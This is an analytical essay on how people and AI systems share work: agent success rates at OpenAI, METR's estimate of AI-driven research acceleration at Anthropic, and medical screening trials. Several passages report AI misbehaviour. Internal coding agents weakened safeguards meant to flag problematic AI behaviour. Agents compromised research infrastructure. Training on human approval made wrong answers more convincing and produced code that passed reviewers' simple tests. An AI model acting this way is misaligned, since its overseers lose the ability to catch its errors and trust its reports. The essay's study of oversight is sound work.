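OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists the main figures.

| Task | March | October | 1 August to 18 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | – |
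| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | – |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | – | 79% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | – | – | 25% |

These are results for the machine alone, but only on tasks that researchers chose to give it. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign, and the effect could be large. Suppose agents complete 80 per cent of easy tasks and 10 per cent of hard ones. If a fifth of the tasks are easy, the overall rate is 24 per cent. If researchers learn what agents are good at and half of the tasks they assign are easy, the rate rises to 45 per cent with no improvement in the agents. Researchers may instead have assigned harder tasks as the agents improved, in which case the figures understate the progress.

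OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks. Some of those tasks might have succeeded without intervention, and an AI classifier judged the outcomes.

Researchers could presumably have done most of the tasks themselves, so the agents mainly save them time. Researchers with agents probably finish more work per day than either researchers or agents alone, because the agents still fail at more than half of the longer tasks. By that measure, Amodei was probably right that software was in a centaur phase, but OpenAI has not published the direct comparison that would confirm it.

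Airline pilots kept the job of monitoring after automation, but at OpenAI, agents are best at monitoring training runs, and writing some of the core software is among the tasks they do worst. The third view, that people move to monitoring and handling exceptions, may therefore be only half right for AI research, because people may still handle the exceptions but lose much of the monitoring to agents.

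When AI agents monitor other agents, someone has to check that the monitoring still works, a problem that autopilots never raised. That person cannot rely on an agent's report alone. EconoTimes mentions an OpenAI incident report from October, which found that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than AI agents at judging what to work on. In interviews summarised by The Rundown AI, they criticised the agents' research judgment. They said the ideas they discussed for the model GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex had helped to generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. The September report found that high-level planning accounted for very little of the text that agents produced. This is weak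 evidence of how much planning people delegate, because a plan may be much shorter than the code that carries it out.

People also used their authority to stop the work. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In August it restricted work on Astra-class models because of early evidence that Astra had critical hacking abilities. The computing power allocated to those models fell by 59 per cent the following week, but work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the computing power this freed. The restriction worked as intended for Astra, but it would have done little to slow AI research overall because the computers could still be used for other classes of model.

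The best outside evidence about Anthropic is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They estimated that since October 2025 its models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

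METR's tentative guess was that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it the company would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check this reasoning. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

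The assessment compares a company with its own past, when it had weaker AI. It is therefore strong evidence of augmentation, but it does not show how much the people contribute. Anthropic's own index comes a little closer to measuring that. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic's model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude counted as leading a task if it completed most of it from a broad instruction under human supervision. The index relies partly on Claude's ratings of the work, so an independent sample of human ratings would make it much more convincing.

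### Mammograms and colonoscopies

A large Swedish trial found that radiologists could do better with AI while spending less time reading mammograms. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast-cancer screening. In the usual kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, a program first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas to help the radiologists.

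Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the number of readings by 44 per cent.

The trial is excellent evidence that hospitals can replace many second readings with a program. It does not show whether the remaining radiologist improves on the program, because it had no group in which the program decided alone. Researchers could partly answer this from the stored images by setting the program to recall as many women as the radiologists did, then counting how many of the known cancers it would have caught. They would still miss cancers in women whom only the program would have recalled, unless those cancers showed up later.

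The trial also tested only one program in one country, and it did not measure deaths. Its results may be partly due to how the organisers divided the work. They decided in advance which mammograms needed a second reader, and similar arrangements did relatively well in the exploratory comparison by Vaccaro and colleagues.

A 2025 study of colonoscopies is the best-known test in medicine of Bainbridge's concern about lost skills. Four Polish centres introduced an AI program that points out possible growths in the bowel, then used it or left it off depending on the date of the examination. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at examinations done without AI in the three months before the program arrived and the three months after. They compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

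| Examinations | Number | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before it arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after it arrived | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that doctors who get used to the program may pay less attention without it. But the comparison between the two periods was not randomised, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed.

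The last row of the table somewhat supports that explanation. Randomised trials have mostly found that such programs raise detection while they are on, yet these doctors found slightly fewer adenomas with the program than without it a few months earlier. The difference is small enough to be chance. If it is real, something other than lost skill probably lowered detection in the second period, such as the heavier workload or a change in the patients. To separate the causes, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months and then test them all without it.

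The study also did not measure the program alone, since the program cannot perform a colonoscopy. Its results are a warning that even experienced doctors' skills may fade within months. How much this would matter depends on how often they have to work without the program.

### Conditions in four kinds of work

The results from software, research and medicine differ partly because the conditions differ. The same conditions also varied among chess, flying and trading.

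| Condition | Chess | Airline flying | Trading | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of machine improvement | About 50 Elo points a year since 2008 | Slow, with certification of new equipment | Fast, since firms update their own programs | Task length doubled about every five months from 2023 to early 2026 |
| Time available to decide | Minutes, or days by correspondence | Seconds to hours | Far below a second while trading, days when setting limits | Seconds to weeks, but less per task as output grows |
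| Outside criterion | Checkmate | Safe arrival, though accidents are too rare to grade most decisions | Profit, though luck hides skill for years | Ranges from proof checkers to none |
| Independence of human errors | Falling, as players learn from engines | High when crews can look outside, low when they share faulty instruments | High where people have private information | Low when people judge from the AI's own account |
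| Chance to practise | Unlimited | Simulators and some hand-flying | Good for strategies, poor for crashes | Shrinks as agents take over routine tasks |
| Legal responsibility | Almost none | Airline, manufacturer and crew | The firm, with an annual certificate from its chief executive | Usually the professional or company using it, with rules still developing |

The figure for general AI comes from METR's estimates of the length of tasks models can complete, as reported by Understanding AI. These rose from four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours in February 2026. More recent figures are harder to find, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' abilities are also becoming harder to measure. Elo points and task lengths are different units, so the table cannot show how many times faster general AI is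 improving than chess engines did. But chess players had years to learn an engine's weaknesses before they disappeared, while programmers may have only a few months to learn those of an AI model.

No single precedent matches general AI on every condition, and the best match depends on the job. Writing code against a good set of tests resembles chess, because the tests check each attempt and the developer can run them again. An agent that can delete a company's data within seconds is more like a trading program, so the company should set hard limits on it in advance. A doctor using a diagnostic program has time to think and sees the patient directly, as the Qantas crew could look at their wing. Someone who uses one assistant for all of these jobs may need to supervise it differently for each.

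Practice is the condition most likely to decline without anyone intending it. Junior programmers used to learn to review code by writing its simple parts. If agents now write those parts, a company saves money immediately but may lack good reviewers in ten years. Airlines faced a similar problem, but they could buy simulators because they knew which emergencies to rehearse. A company that uses AI for many kinds of work would have to decide which skills are worth keeping.

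### An AI system can influence the person judging it

Developers train language models partly on human approval, so people's judgments of a model's answers help shape its later answers. The table leaves out this difference from the earlier machines. Chess engines also influence people, and players have largely stopped questioning their evaluations, but developers built the engines to win games. Likewise, nobody trained an autopilot to produce readings that pilots would approve of.

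This can make reviewers less useful even if the model is not trying to deceive anyone. Suppose a model gets 10 per cent of its answers wrong, and reviewers notice half of the mistakes. Training against their verdicts removes only the mistakes they notice. The model is now wrong 5 per cent of the time, but the same reviewers, though just as skilled as before, catch none of the remaining mistakes.

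In an experiment published in 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues asked people to judge a language model's answers under time pressure, before and after the model was trained on human feedback. The training made the model's answers more convincing without making it better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on programming problems. On the programming problems, the trained model tended to write code that was harder to read or that passed the simple tests people were likely to try.

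In terms of the override condition, the training lowered the share of errors that people catch. A company that has measured how well its reviewers catch one model's errors therefore cannot assume they will do as well with the next model. It would have to measure again, using errors it planted or could confirm independently.

King argues that science suits AI because nature is honest, in the sense that experiments may be noisy but the physical world does not try to deceive the scientist. This is still true when an AI runs the experiment, but the scientist may see only the AI's description of the result. Luu's fake video is a small example of this problem. He found out what had happened by going back to the real program, and a scientist could do the same by keeping the raw measurements and repeating some experiments without the AI.

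An AI's influence can also improve human judgment. An AI that points to the exact line where a program fails gives the reviewer something to verify, and the contractors in the 2024 code-review study did well with that kind of help. The danger is greatest when reviewers have too little time to look beyond the explanation. People supervising several agents at once are increasingly in this position. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10 per cent of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week.

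### How long the human phase may last

Amodei expects the period in which people improve on AI in software to be very short. METR's findings on Anthropic are the best reason to take this prediction seriously, because AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the period further. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that nothing else, such as a shortage of computing power, slows the process. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but bottlenecks often become obvious only once other parts of a process speed up.

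Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect society as a whole to change more slowly. They accept that AI is transformative but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, repeats their example of medicine, where AI may find new drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor et al. do not treat such delays as fixed, and want institutions to reform.

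Narayanan and Kapoor set out the case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. One of their examples is a program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but outside researchers found that in use at a hospital it missed two-thirds of cases and produced many false alarms. The risk of such failures gives hospitals good reason to adopt new tools slowly. The Swedish mammography trial enrolled its first women in 2021 and reported its full results in 2026, when the program it tested was about five years old.

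OpenAI shows how quickly an organisation can change when it faces few obstacles. The median researcher used about $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, at list prices. One team at the company stopped holding help sessions for colleagues because so few people came. Johnston and colleagues found that nearly everyone at OpenAI used Codex, while use outside the company was lower and more uneven. They work for OpenAI or are paid by it, but their finding is consistent with both sides of the argument, because the pace of change can depend on institutions in hospitals and airlines and on AI's abilities in the companies that develop it.

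The two forecasts also concern different dates, since one is about when a person stops improving the machine's results and the other is about when an institution stops requiring a person. If machines improve quickly and institutions change slowly, the first date may come years before the second. In those years, people would keep their jobs and their legal responsibility even though their overrides did more harm than good. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is a good reason to expect people to keep approving diagnoses for years, but it doesn't show that their approval will make the diagnoses better.

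A company may also stop having people review AI-written code because review is slow and expensive, long before anyone has shown that they no longer catch anything important. Many developers already commit such code without always checking it, and no regulator has to approve that decision. To test whether human review still helps before ending it, a company could plant known faults in a small share of the code, compare how many its people, its AI reviewers and the two together catch, and remove the faults before release.
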